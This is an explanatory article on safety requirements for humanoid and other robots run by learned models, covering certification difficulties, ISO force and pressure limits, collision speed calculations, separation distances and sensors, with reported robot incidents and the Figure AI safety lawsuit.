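# Safety requirements for humanoid and other AI-driven robots: force limits, separation distances and remote model updates

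## Why is a robot run by a learned model hard to certify?

Humanoids, quadrupeds, mobile manipulators and collaborative arms are robots that can work alongside people without a fence. A collaborative arm, or cobot, is a jointed arm on a fixed base, built to keep any contact with a person mild. A mobile manipulator is an arm on a driving base. A quadruped walks on four legs and mostly carries cameras and other sensors. A humanoid has a trunk and two arms and moves on two legs or on wheels. Its makers want it to use the same doors, stairs and tools as people.

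No agreed boundary separates humanoids from other robots. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the report of an IEEE study group, Prather and Keller (2025) declined to define the class and proposed grading all robots by what they can do. They put the average current humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, nearly always with a shell of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. On their example mobility scale, level 0 robots are fixed to the floor and level 1 robots stand stably with the power off. Level 2 robots stay upright only under active control, level 3 robots can also step or jump, and level 4 robots can hold on with their limbs. Cobots and most wheeled robots are at level 0 or 1, while a two-legged humanoid is at a higher level and can fall on someone if it loses power.

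### From camera image to joint command

A conventional industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed. Newer robots replace that program with a learned model, a neural network trained on data to turn sensor readings and instructions into movements. One common kind, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, takes camera images and a sentence as input and outputs movement. The Chinese maker Galbot has developed VLA models for industrial work, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Its competitor UBTECH says such a model controls the Walker S3, a 59 kg humanoid that walks at up to 2 metres per second, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*.

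Suppose someone tells such a robot to put a box on a shelf. The network converts the instruction and a camera image of the scene into lists of numbers, combines them with the current joint angles, and computes the next short stretch of movement, usually as target positions for the hands or joints. Motor controllers then calculate, hundreds of times a second or more, how hard each motor must push to reach its target. The cycle repeats with each new image. No line of code defines a box, a shelf or a person's hand. The network's responses to them come from its training data, typically recordings of people steering the robot and trials in simulation.

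A legged robot also needs a balancing controller, software that keeps it upright and is often itself learned. The controller reads the tilt sensors and joint angles and shifts the hips, swings an arm or takes a step before the robot topples. It runs faster than the learned model and does not direct the task. If the model commands a long reach, the controller moves the rest of the body to make the reach possible.

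A dangerous movement can therefore come from either piece of software, and a bystander cannot tell which. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes a customer shoving a humanoid on the shoulder in a shop in Saratov, Russia. Seconds later, the robot moved towards him, kicking and flailing until staff held it down. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* suggests the movements may have been an attempt to regain balance, but it cites no expert. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) lists a programmed routine, contact sensors and a remote operator as other possible causes. Neither the maker nor the shop seems to have published a cause.

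### How machines have been certified

Machinery makers have a settled way of showing that a machine is safe enough, which begins with a list of hazards. For an arm at a workbench, the list would include crushing a hand against the table, striking a head, dropping a load, and starting up while someone is doing maintenance. For each hazard, they carry out a risk assessment that considers how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether a person could get out of the way. They then reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design (such as using a weaker motor or rounding an edge), otherwise by adding guards, and only as a last resort by adding warnings.

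A protective measure that depends on the control system is a safety function, meaning its failure would raise the risk of injury. For example, a robot arm may be required to stop within half a second when someone opens the gate. This requirement has an input, an output and a time limit, so an engineer can state it in one sentence and test whether the machine meets it.

Functional safety is the discipline of showing that safety functions work reliably enough, including when parts fail. Its main measure is the dangerous failure rate (PFHd), the probability per hour that a safety function fails dangerously. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, has five performance levels (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508 and its counterpart for machinery, IEC 62061, use safety integrity levels (SIL) instead. The two scales correspond as follows.

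| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL d is a common grade for the protective stop of an industrial robot. At its weaker end, it allows one dangerous failure in a million hours of continuous running, or about 114 years. The risk assessment sets the required grade, which is higher when the possible injury is more severe or harder to avoid.

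Engineers calculate the PFHd from the expected time to dangerous failure of each sensor, relay and chip, whether a second channel can take over, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and how likely a single cause is to disable both channels. This works because hardware fails more or less at random, at measurable rates. Software does not wear out. A programming error is present from the first day and has the same effect whenever the same conditions recur, so the standards require a disciplined development process for software: a written specification, a design that follows from it, code reviews, and tests that trace back to each requirement.

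### Where a learned model falls outside the method

The certification process starts from a specification, which a learned model lacks. A robot can put a box on a shelf in endlessly many acceptable ways, and nobody can write down which joint commands would be correct for a given camera image and which would not. A reviewer therefore has nothing to check the network against, and its weights (the numbers adjusted in training, often billions of them) do not divide into parts that correspond to particular requirements. A tester cannot say what share of possible situations the tests have covered. Even the PFHd is poorly defined, because failures cannot be counted until someone has defined what a failure is. The computer chip may work perfectly while the network running on it computes a command that drives a metal hand into someone's face.

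People in the industry often call traditional industrial robots "deterministic" and humanoids with learned models "probabilistic", as in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in mid-2026. The distinction is only roughly right, because engineers can make many networks return exactly the same output for the same input. Doing so would not help much, however, because a camera hardly ever delivers the same image twice, and nobody can say in advance which small change in light or clutter will produce a different movement.

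Showing by testing alone that a robot is safe enough would take a maker millions of hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the maker needs T = ln(20)/10⁻⁶, or about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would need about four months. For the stronger end of PL d, the figure is 30 million hours. The hours count only if they resemble real use. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data-annotation company iMerit, who gives the example of a home with children, pets, changing light and half-hidden objects. Koetsier adds that a polished demonstration covers only ideal conditions. Cass's company has a commercial interest in the matter, but the point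 doesn't depend on his word. If the maker changes the weights, it must start the count again unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect safety.

Nobody certifies the task program of a conventional robot. The engineer who installs an arm may program it to swing almost anywhere, and safety depends on a separate controller that caps the speed and stops the arm when a person comes too close. A learned model could be treated the same way, as a source of commands that nobody needs to trust. This seems to be the most promising route, but it only covers hazards for which someone can write a limit without knowing the task. The controller could cap hand speed, for example, but it couldn't keep the robot from putting a hot pan where a child can reach it.

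The balancing controller is also harder to treat as untrusted, because a legged robot may need it to stop safely. Existing rules offer limited help because, as Prather and Keller point out, most robot standards assume a fixed or statically stable machine. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

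### Deployment and injuries by late 2026

Humanoids have moved quickly from laboratories into sales, but estimates of how many have shipped vary widely. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Another Chinese industry report, which Tao and Zhang (2026) covered in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, put the Chinese figure above 40,000. These sources may well define "humanoid" differently. Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

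Few of these robots do factory work. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives industrial and commercial uses more than 70%, which is compatible with Counterpoint's breakdown only if "commercial" includes much of what Counterpoint counts as entertainment. According to Counterpoint, factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage in December. In mid-2026 the American maker Agility had robots working in an auto-parts plant, but inside a Plexiglas cage. The humanoids that come closest to strangers are therefore mostly robots that perform or guide shoppers, and the best-known incidents of 2026 involved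 performing robots.

In March, a dancing humanoid at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked items off a table while employees tried to restrain it. Employees said someone had selected the high-energy dance by accident, according to ABC7's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). The restaurant chain denied any malfunction and said the movements were preprogrammed, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*.

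The other widely shared video came from an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, where a G1, a small humanoid made by Unitree, was giving a martial-arts show. A kindergarten boy leaned in, and the robot's spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reported that he was apparently not seriously injured. Lim also reports that a G1's swinging arm injured a child at a festival in Shanxi in March. Infobae describes a G1 that hit a child in the face during a dance, which may be the same event. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers maintained the kicking robot had functioned "as intended".

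In both the restaurant and the park, the robot seems to have been playing back a fixed routine, so neither case is evidence that a learned model chose a harmful action. In both cases, the robot lacked a working safety function that would stop the routine, or at least weaken it, when a person came within reach.

Makers of humanoids told the Wall Street Journal that they were unaware of anyone whom one of the robots had seriously hurt or killed. This is weak evidence, because it comes from the companies with the most to lose and covers only the incidents they have heard about. Outsiders learn of incidents largely from videos that happen to spread. Nobody appears to publish the hours that humanoids spend near people, and a count of zero cannot be turned into a rate without them. If 38,000 robots had each spent 100 hours near people without a serious injury, the same arithmetic as above would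 put the rate below about 0.8 per million hours. With 10 hours each, the limit would be about 8 per million hours.

Older robots have a longer record, which includes deaths. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, from The Machine Record, describes a 2018 accident in which a worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell and had the cell restarted. The worker watched two cycles, stepped in during the third and died when the arm came down. The robot was repeating a fixed cycle, but its predictable software did not protect the worker. Only a safety function that stopped the arm when someone entered could have done so.

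Nobody can yet certify the learned model itself, so the case for a robot's safety has to rest largely on external limits on force, speed and distance. That case depends on whether the limits hold whatever the model commands, and whether they still hold after the manufacturer replaces the model.

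## How hard may a robot press or strike a person?

A robot that works without a fence will eventually touch someone. Power and force limiting protects people by keeping the force and pressure of each contact below set limits. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) described the method in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, and in 2025 moved the content into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition became a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A maker who follows it can presume that the robot meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

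### Clamping and impact, force and pressure

In a clamping contact, which ISO calls quasi-static, the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand between the gripper and a table. In an impact, which ISO calls transient contact, the robot hits a body part that is free to move, and the two separate within a fraction of a second. The limits are higher for impacts because people can bear more force when it is brief.

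Each kind of contact has a force limit and a pressure limit. Force is the total push, in newtons (N); a 1 kg bag of sugar presses on a table with about 10 N. Pressure is force divided by contact area. A padded forearm and the corner of a metal box can both push with 100 N, but the corner concentrates that push on a few square millimetres. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine the two limits in one curve. For a contact area A, a pressure limit p and a force limit F_max, the permissible force is

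F(A) = p × A, as long as A is smaller than F_max/p, and F_max for any larger area.

The clamping limits for the breastbone are a pressure of 120 N/cm² and a force of 140 N. The pressure limit is stricter for contact areas smaller than about 1.2 cm², so a corner with an area of 0.1 cm² may press with only 12 N.

The limits in the table below come from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. ISO/TS 15066 contains the same limits.

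| Body region | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | no value |
| Face | 110 | 65 | no value |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 300 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 190–220 | 150 | 300 |
| Hand and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Thigh and knee | 220–250 | 220 | 440 |
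| Lower leg | 210–220 | 130 | 260 |

A range means that the limit differs between points in the region. Outside the head, the impact limits are twice the clamping limits for both pressure and force. The specification's table of contents, published by the German standards body DIN, lists the limits in an "informative" annex, which in standards means guidance.

### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz with 100 volunteers from industry and the general public. The researchers pressed a small angular plunger against points on the body until the pressure began to hurt. They used an algometer, a rod that a supervisor drives forward with a hand crank. Behrens and Pliske, who later used the same type of device, explain that the volunteer holds a switch and presses it at the first slight pain, which makes the rod spring back.

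For each of 29 body points, the pressure limit is the third quartile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that pressure. A robot that presses right at the limit will therefore hurt most people slightly, even though the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* summarises the specification's aim as contact without pain or injury.

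The force limits have a different origin from the pressure limits and concern injury rather than pain. DGUV's research institute took them from a review of 180 publications and set them below the threshold for grade 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The doubling for impacts also comes from earlier publications, which gave factors of at least two. DGUV considered both the force limits and the doubling sufficiently conservative but noted that further research was under way.

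### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer can't program a robot to "strike with at most 280 N", because the force depends on what the robot hits. A limit on speed is easier to enforce, and a simple model of the collision connects the two. It treats the robot and the struck part of the person as two masses, with the soft tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. Squeezing a spring until it pushes back with force F takes the energy

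E = F²/2k.

This energy comes from the movement of the two masses towards each other. At closing speed v it is

E = ½μv², with 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot.

The quantity μ, the reduced mass, is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. It appears because a person who is free to move gets pushed along, so only part of the robot's energy goes into squeezing the tissue. Setting the two expressions equal gives the highest permissible speed:

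v = F/√(μk).

For the chest, DGUV gives an impact limit of 280 N (twice 140 N) and a stiffness of 25 N/mm. If 40 kg of the person's body moves with the chest, a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg gives a reduced mass μ of 3.6 kg and a permissible speed of about 0.93 m/s. For an 80 kg robot that walks into someone as one rigid body, μ is 26.7 kg and the permissible speed drops to about 0.34 m/s. At these speeds, the chest absorbs 1.6 joules and compresses by 11 mm in both cases.

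The assumed 40 kg affects the heavy walking robot's limit more than the arm's. With 80 kg instead, the arm's limit falls only from 0.93 to 0.91 m/s, while the walking robot's falls to 0.28 m/s. Picking up a 5 kg box also lowers the 4 kg arm's limit, from 0.93 to about 0.65 m/s, which is why DGUV considers heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of protection.

The 59 kg Walker S3 humanoid can walk at up to 2 m/s. If it hit someone's chest at that speed with its whole mass, the formula would give a force of about 1,500 N, more than five times the limit. The real force could be quite different, because a chest doesn't behave like a simple spring when pushed in by 6 cm. Still, a humanoid of this size can't rely on force limits alone while walking at full speed near people.

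The model does not account for how such a robot's effective mass changes with posture. An outstretched arm with loose joints may strike with an effective mass of only a few kilograms, but locking the joints adds some of the trunk's mass. The model also assumes that the motors stop pushing at first contact, but a balancing controller may step into the person to keep the robot upright. The formula also leaves out the energy that gravity adds in a fall.

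When a robot clamps part of the body, such as a hand against a table, the person can't move away, so μ becomes the robot's full effective mass. With the hand's stiffness of 75 N/mm and an impact limit of 280 N, a 4 kg arm may hit it at no more than about 0.5 m/s. After the first peak, the force depends on how hard the motors keep pushing, so the robot also needs a limit on motor torque. Stopping on contact reduces this lasting force but comes too late to reduce the peak, which in the chest example occurs about 19 milliseconds after the 4 kg arm first touches the person.

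### Measuring a contact

Engineers check the result with an instrument that mimics the body. Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012), in *Collaborative Robotics*, described an early prototype that reproduced how much different body regions give under force. In DGUV's version, a force sensor sits behind a spring, and a layer of soft material imitates flesh. The spring's stiffness is 150 N/mm for the forehead, 75 N/mm for the face or hand, 25 N/mm for the chest and 10 N/mm for the abdomen. The instrument also measures how pressure spreads over the contact surface.

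The tester uses the risk assessment to choose plausible contacts, such as a gripper coming down on a hand. The tester then fixes the instrument where each contact would occur, lets the robot run into it and records the signal at least 1,000 times a second. For clamping, the lasting force must stay below the clamping limit and any short peak below the impact limit. For a free impact, only the peak counts. If either force or pressure is too high, the contact fails the test. The engineer then lowers the robot's force or speed settings and, if the pressure is still too high, adds padding or enlarges the contact surface.

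Fixing the instrument in place makes an impact test stricter, because the instrument can't recoil as a person would. In the model above, this raises the reading by 5% for the 4 kg arm and 73% for the 80 kg robot. A force figure for a humanoid is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test.

Under DGUV's rules, the tester may count only those limits on force and speed that the robot enforces through safety functions, and must switch off all other limits or assume the worst case. This is especially important for robots with learned models, because the tester can't count on a network having learned to move gently around people.

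DGUV also expects new measurements after the program changes, because a new path can create new contacts. A few well-chosen measurements may be enough for a cobot with a fixed path. If a learned model controls the robot, the tester would have to measure at the highest speed and force that the safety functions permit, and on every robot surface that could reach a person.

### Newer pain research

The limits may be too high for much of the body. Behrens and Pliske summarise three studies that the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF carried out with more than 100 volunteers between 2015 and 2019. The researchers repeated the clamping tests with the algometer and added impact tests with a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg. They strapped the volunteer's body part in place and released the pendulum from increasing heights until the volunteer said "stop" at the first slight pain. Volunteers wore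 sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before the blow. The researchers used a padded, blunt striker to determine the force limits and a harder one with rounded edges to determine the pressure limits.

The table compares the force limits for some of the body points. Fraunhofer again used the third quartile.

| Body point | Clamping, ISO/TS 15066 (N) | Clamping, Fraunhofer (N) | Impact, ISO/TS 15066 (N) | Impact, Fraunhofer (N) |
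|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 100 | no value | 130 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 50 | no value | 70 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 90 | 280 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 80 |
| Outer upper arm | 150 | 100 | 300 | 130 |
| Back of the weaker hand | 140 | 140 | 280 | 250 |
| Thigh | 220 | 160 | 440 | 220 |
| Shin | 130 | 150 | 260 | 270 |

The old limits are still fairly sound for hands and shins but too high for the trunk. The highest impact threshold in the breastbone sample was about 240 N, below the old limit of 280 N. Permissible speed is proportional to the force limit, so lowering the limit from 280 N to 110 N reduces the permissible speed to 0.36 m/s for the 4 kg arm and 0.13 m/s for the 80 kg robot.

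Fraunhofer measured the onset of pain, so these results do not show that a 280 N impact injures anyone. The old force limits aim to prevent injury, and the doctors involved found that pain begins well below the forces that cause severe injuries. But if the aim is contact without pain, the old limits for the trunk are too high.

The pressure limits are also in doubt. Fraunhofer repeated the Mainz experiment with only 11 people and got much lower thresholds, for example 40 N/cm² instead of 140 on the abdomen and 100 instead of 300 on the pad of the forefinger. The two laboratories agreed better on force, so the difference may lie in how they measured or analysed pressure. Behrens and Pliske cite a South Korean study from 2019 with results close to their own, and they recommend their lower values for future standards. Summaries of ISO 10218-2:2025 by IBF Solutions and others mention limit values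 but don't give the numbers, so a designer should check the standard itself before relying on either set.

### People, heads and objects that the limits do not cover

All the volunteers in both studies were adults. Fraunhofer excluded anyone above working age, and doctors turned away people with conditions that might put them at risk or distort the results. Even among these healthy adults, the clamping force at which the breastbone began to hurt ranged from 10 to 158 N. Neither study shows what a child, a person with brittle bones or someone on blood thinners can tolerate. DGUV's guidance doesn't cover household or service robots.

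The contact formula can be misleading for children. Replacing the 40 kg of an adult's trunk with a 15 kg child raises the permissible speed of the 80 kg robot from 0.34 to 0.50 m/s. The lighter body flies backwards more easily, which reduces the force on the chest, but the formula does not account for the child's landing. DGUV requires that the contact not knock the person over but gives no numerical limit for this. The adult limit of 220 N is not a sound basis for judging what would have been safe in a case like that of the boy in Xinjiang whom a G1 kicked in the abdomen during a performance.

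Head contact is a problem for adults too. DGUV wants workplaces laid out to prevent it, even if people misuse the robot in foreseeable ways. Where this isn't fully possible, the maker must minimize and measure such contacts, and the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. Slides by Fraunhofer IFF are stricter and describe impacts to the head and neck as not allowed. A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* would set contact limits for machines in general, but only for the body up to the shoulders.

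An engineer can keep a cobot's arm low over a table, but a humanoid of average height has its hands near the head of a seated adult or a standing child and must raise them further to reach a shelf. With Fraunhofer's 70 N limit for the jaw, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a head of about 4.5 kg, the formula allows a 4 kg arm to move at no more than about 0.18 m/s, so a half-metre reach takes almost three seconds.

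A robot that stays within force and pressure limits can still injure someone with the object it is holding. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that when the specification came out, Roberta Nelson Shea of the cobot maker Universal Robots asked an industry conference whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable. Pressure limits based on a blunt plunger don't indicate when a blade will cut skin, and neither force nor pressure limits prevent burns from a hot pan. In a factory, the company that installs the cobot assesses the tool and the workpiece together with the arm. A general-purpose humanoid picks up a new object every few minutes, and nobody has assessed each one beforehand. Its maker can restrict it to a list of harmless objects, but then safety depends on the learned model recognising them correctly.

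### Class I and Class II robots

ISO 10218-1:2025, the companion standard for the robot itself, divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, Class I covers very weak robots that, on a reasonable assessment, pose no significant hazard, and Class II covers all others. The safety functions of a Class I robot usually need only performance level (PL) b, while the protective stop of a Class II robot needs PL d.

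According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard includes a test to determine the maximum force per manipulator (arm) for Class I robots, so a maker can't simply declare a robot weak enough to qualify. The measurements described above apply instead to a particular tool, task and body region. A Class I robot's construction should limit its force, so its safety depends less on software or on the output of a learned model. A small arm for light assembly might qualify, but a full-size humanoid that lifts boxes is unlikely to, because the strength it needs to lift them could also hurt someone.

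### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, has accused the company of ignoring this kind of danger. Figure AI is an American company that builds humanoids for factories and homes. Gruendel sued it in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

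According to the law firm DDG's summary, Gruendel's complaint against Figure AI refers to impact tests in which the F.02 model could exert far more force than it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a robot that struck a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, adds that the robot was malfunctioning and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. Figure AI replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

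Under the contact formula, a 4 kg arm hitting a forehead at 2 m/s would exert roughly 1,100 N, more than eight times the clamping limit, and a faster or heavier arm would exert more. High impact forces are therefore physically plausible, but this doesn't confirm the test results in the complaint. Judging those results would require knowing how fast the robot moved, which part of it struck, how stiff the instrument was and whether the safety functions were switched on. A test of the robot's full strength could produce an alarming figure even if the robot had effective limits in normal use.

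Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. Bloomberg Law reported on the case three days after the filing, and there is no known ruling on the allegations.

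## How far must a robot stay from people?

Under the contact limits, an 80 kg humanoid may walk into an adult's chest at no more than about 0.34 m/s, roughly a fifth of normal walking pace. A robot that moves faster than its contact limits allow must stop before a person can reach it, using a method called speed and separation monitoring. IBF Solutions lists this method among those in ISO 10218-2:2025, alongside power and force limiting and hand-guided control, in which a person leads the robot by hand.

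### From detection to stop

A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and a separate safety controller calculates the distance the robot needs to stop in time at its current speed. If the person comes close to that distance, the controller slows the robot, which shortens the distance needed. If the person keeps coming, the controller stops the robot. Some installations use fixed zones instead of calculating this distance continuously. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot runs at full speed while the person is in a green zone, slows down when the person is in a yellow zone and stops when the person is in a red zone.

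The distance needed is the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the sum that ISO/TS 15066 uses:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table gives the separation distance for an arm that stops 0.3 s after detection and for a humanoid that takes 1.1 s. The humanoid's time comes from *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), in which Ding, Cui and colleagues put a Unitree G1 behind a light curtain at Siemens. Both robots move towards the person at 1 m/s, start braking after 0.1 s and slow down at a constant rate. The sensor terms are assumptions.

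| Term | What it covers | Arm (m) | Walking humanoid (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | the person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 0.48 | 1.76 |
| S_r | the robot's travel before it brakes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| S_s | the robot's braking distance | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | how far a body part can reach past the sensor's boundary undetected | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Z_d + Z_r | errors in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.10 | 0.10 |
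| S_p | total | 0.88 | 2.56 |

The distance the person travels is the largest term in both cases. Unless a sensor measures the person's speed, the engineer assumes 1.6 m/s, so every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 cm to that distance.

Published separation distances for small robot arms vary widely. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a UR3, a small cobot, at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m for the larger UR10e at 5 m/s, before most of the sensor terms are added. The calculation uses a braking distance of 50 mm, which is hard to reconcile with the stated braking time of 0.1 s. An arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to a stop in that time travels 250 mm, which raises the total to 0.44 m.

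The controller can also use the sum in reverse, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes, to find the highest safe speed at the current distance S. If the robot reacts after time T_r and brakes at a constant rate a, if the person approaches at v_h, and if C now stands for all the sensor terms together, then

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h.

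The arm in the table brakes at 5 m/s². It may move at 1 m/s when the person is 0.88 m away and at 0.51 m/s at 0.6 m. It must be still when the person is 0.36 m away.

### Fixed sensors and ISO 13855

A light curtain at the entrance to a robot cell registers that someone has come in but can't follow the person any further. The engineer therefore has to calculate one distance in advance. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, long used the formula

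S = K·T + C,

where K is the person's approach speed, T the total time from detection to standstill, and C the reach past the sensor. K·T is the same quantity as S_h above. The robot's own travel drops out as long as the engineer measures S from the curtain to the nearest point the robot can reach.

For a light curtain, C = 8(d − 14), where d is the thickness in millimetres of the thinnest object that the curtain reliably detects. With d = 30 mm, C is 128 mm, and the curtain must stand 0.61 m from the arm's reach and 1.89 m from the humanoid's. The humanoid's distance is longer than the short side of the 3 m × 1.5 m workspace in which Ding and colleagues ran their robot. Their 1.1 s appears to include only the normal radio delay of up to 39 ms. The robot may take up to 192 ms to treat the radio link as lost, and that delay increases the distance to about 2.2 m.

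The 2024 edition replaces C with two terms, one for reach and one for other effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. It also adds a term for a hazard that moves towards the person:

S_M = v₀T − ½bt_m² + ½at_c²

Here v₀ is the robot's speed at detection, b its braking rate and t_m its braking time. The last part allows for a robot that is still accelerating at rate a during the control system's response time t_c. For the humanoid in the table, which walks at a steady 1 m/s, S_M is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 m, which equals S_r + S_s.

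ISO limits the standard to people aged 14 and over who walk or reach towards a machine, not those who run, jump or fall. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 3.3 m in 1.1 s. The kindergarten boy whom a G1 kicked in Xinjiang was far below the minimum age.

### A humanoid in an aisle or a kitchen

At 2 m/s, the top speed of the Walker S3, the humanoid's own travel doubles to 1.2 m and the total distance rises to 3.16 m. The distance needed is probably longer, because the calculation assumes that a fast 59 kg robot can stop as quickly as the smaller G1.

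Suppose a humanoid that walks at 1 m/s stops whenever someone is within 2.56 m. In a narrow aisle, each person walking past at 1.6 m/s would stop it for 3.2 s. With one passer-by every ten seconds, the robot would lose about a third of its working time, and with one every three seconds it would never move. In the middle of a 3 m × 4 m kitchen, it could not walk at 1 m/s while anyone else was in the room, because every point of the kitchen is within 2.5 m of the centre.

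Slowing down helps a wheeled robot more than a legged one. A wheeled robot that brakes at 1 m/s² takes less time to stop when it is moving slowly, so it may still move at 0.34 m/s with someone 1 m away. Ding and colleagues point out that a humanoid told to stop mid-step generally has to put its foot down first, so its stopping time doesn't fall with speed in the same way. If the designer has to assume the full 1.1 s stopping time at every speed, the robot must stand still whenever anyone is within 1.96 m.

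### What the sensors can and cannot detect

Joe Falco of the US standards institute NIST explained in Tech Briefs' *How Do Collaborative Robots Spot Human Operators* that the safety standards leave the choice of sensor largely to the company that installs the robot. The grades below are typical of certified products, but a designer still needs the certificate for the exact model.

| Sensor | What it detects | Typical grade | Blind spots |
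|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | anything that interrupts a row of beams | up to PL e | people who are already past the beams |
| Safety laser scanner | distance to objects in one flat plane | PL d | anything above or below the plane |
| Safety-rated 3D camera | distance to surfaces across its field of view | PL c or d | areas behind objects; glare, dust and shiny surfaces |
| Radar | distance and movement, even in dust or darkness | up to PL d | small body parts; people behind metal objects |
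| Proximity-sensing skin | a body within a few centimetres | up to PL d | everything further away |
| Sensors mounted in the room | people anywhere in view of the fixed positions | that of the device used | areas behind furniture or the robot; rooms without sensors |

Mobile robots usually detect people with laser scanners. In a demonstration that Falco described, the scanners were set to detect people's ankles. A scanner at that height can miss someone who leans over a table with an arm stretched out, and that arm is level with a humanoid's hands. The Norwegian company Sonair offers an ultrasonic sensor that covers 180° in both directions up to 5 m away. Its dangerous failure rate is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, according to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, which relies on the maker's figures. At that rate, the sensor would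 account for at most 15% of the dangerous failures that PL d allows for the whole safety function, leaving the rest for the controller and the brakes.

Sensor skin moves with the robot and has no blind spots where it covers the surface, but its range is very short. Himmelsbach and colleagues give a range of two to five centimetres for Bosch's APAS system. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 5 cm in 31 ms, which is less time than most arms need to stop, so the skin can soften a collision but seldom prevent one.

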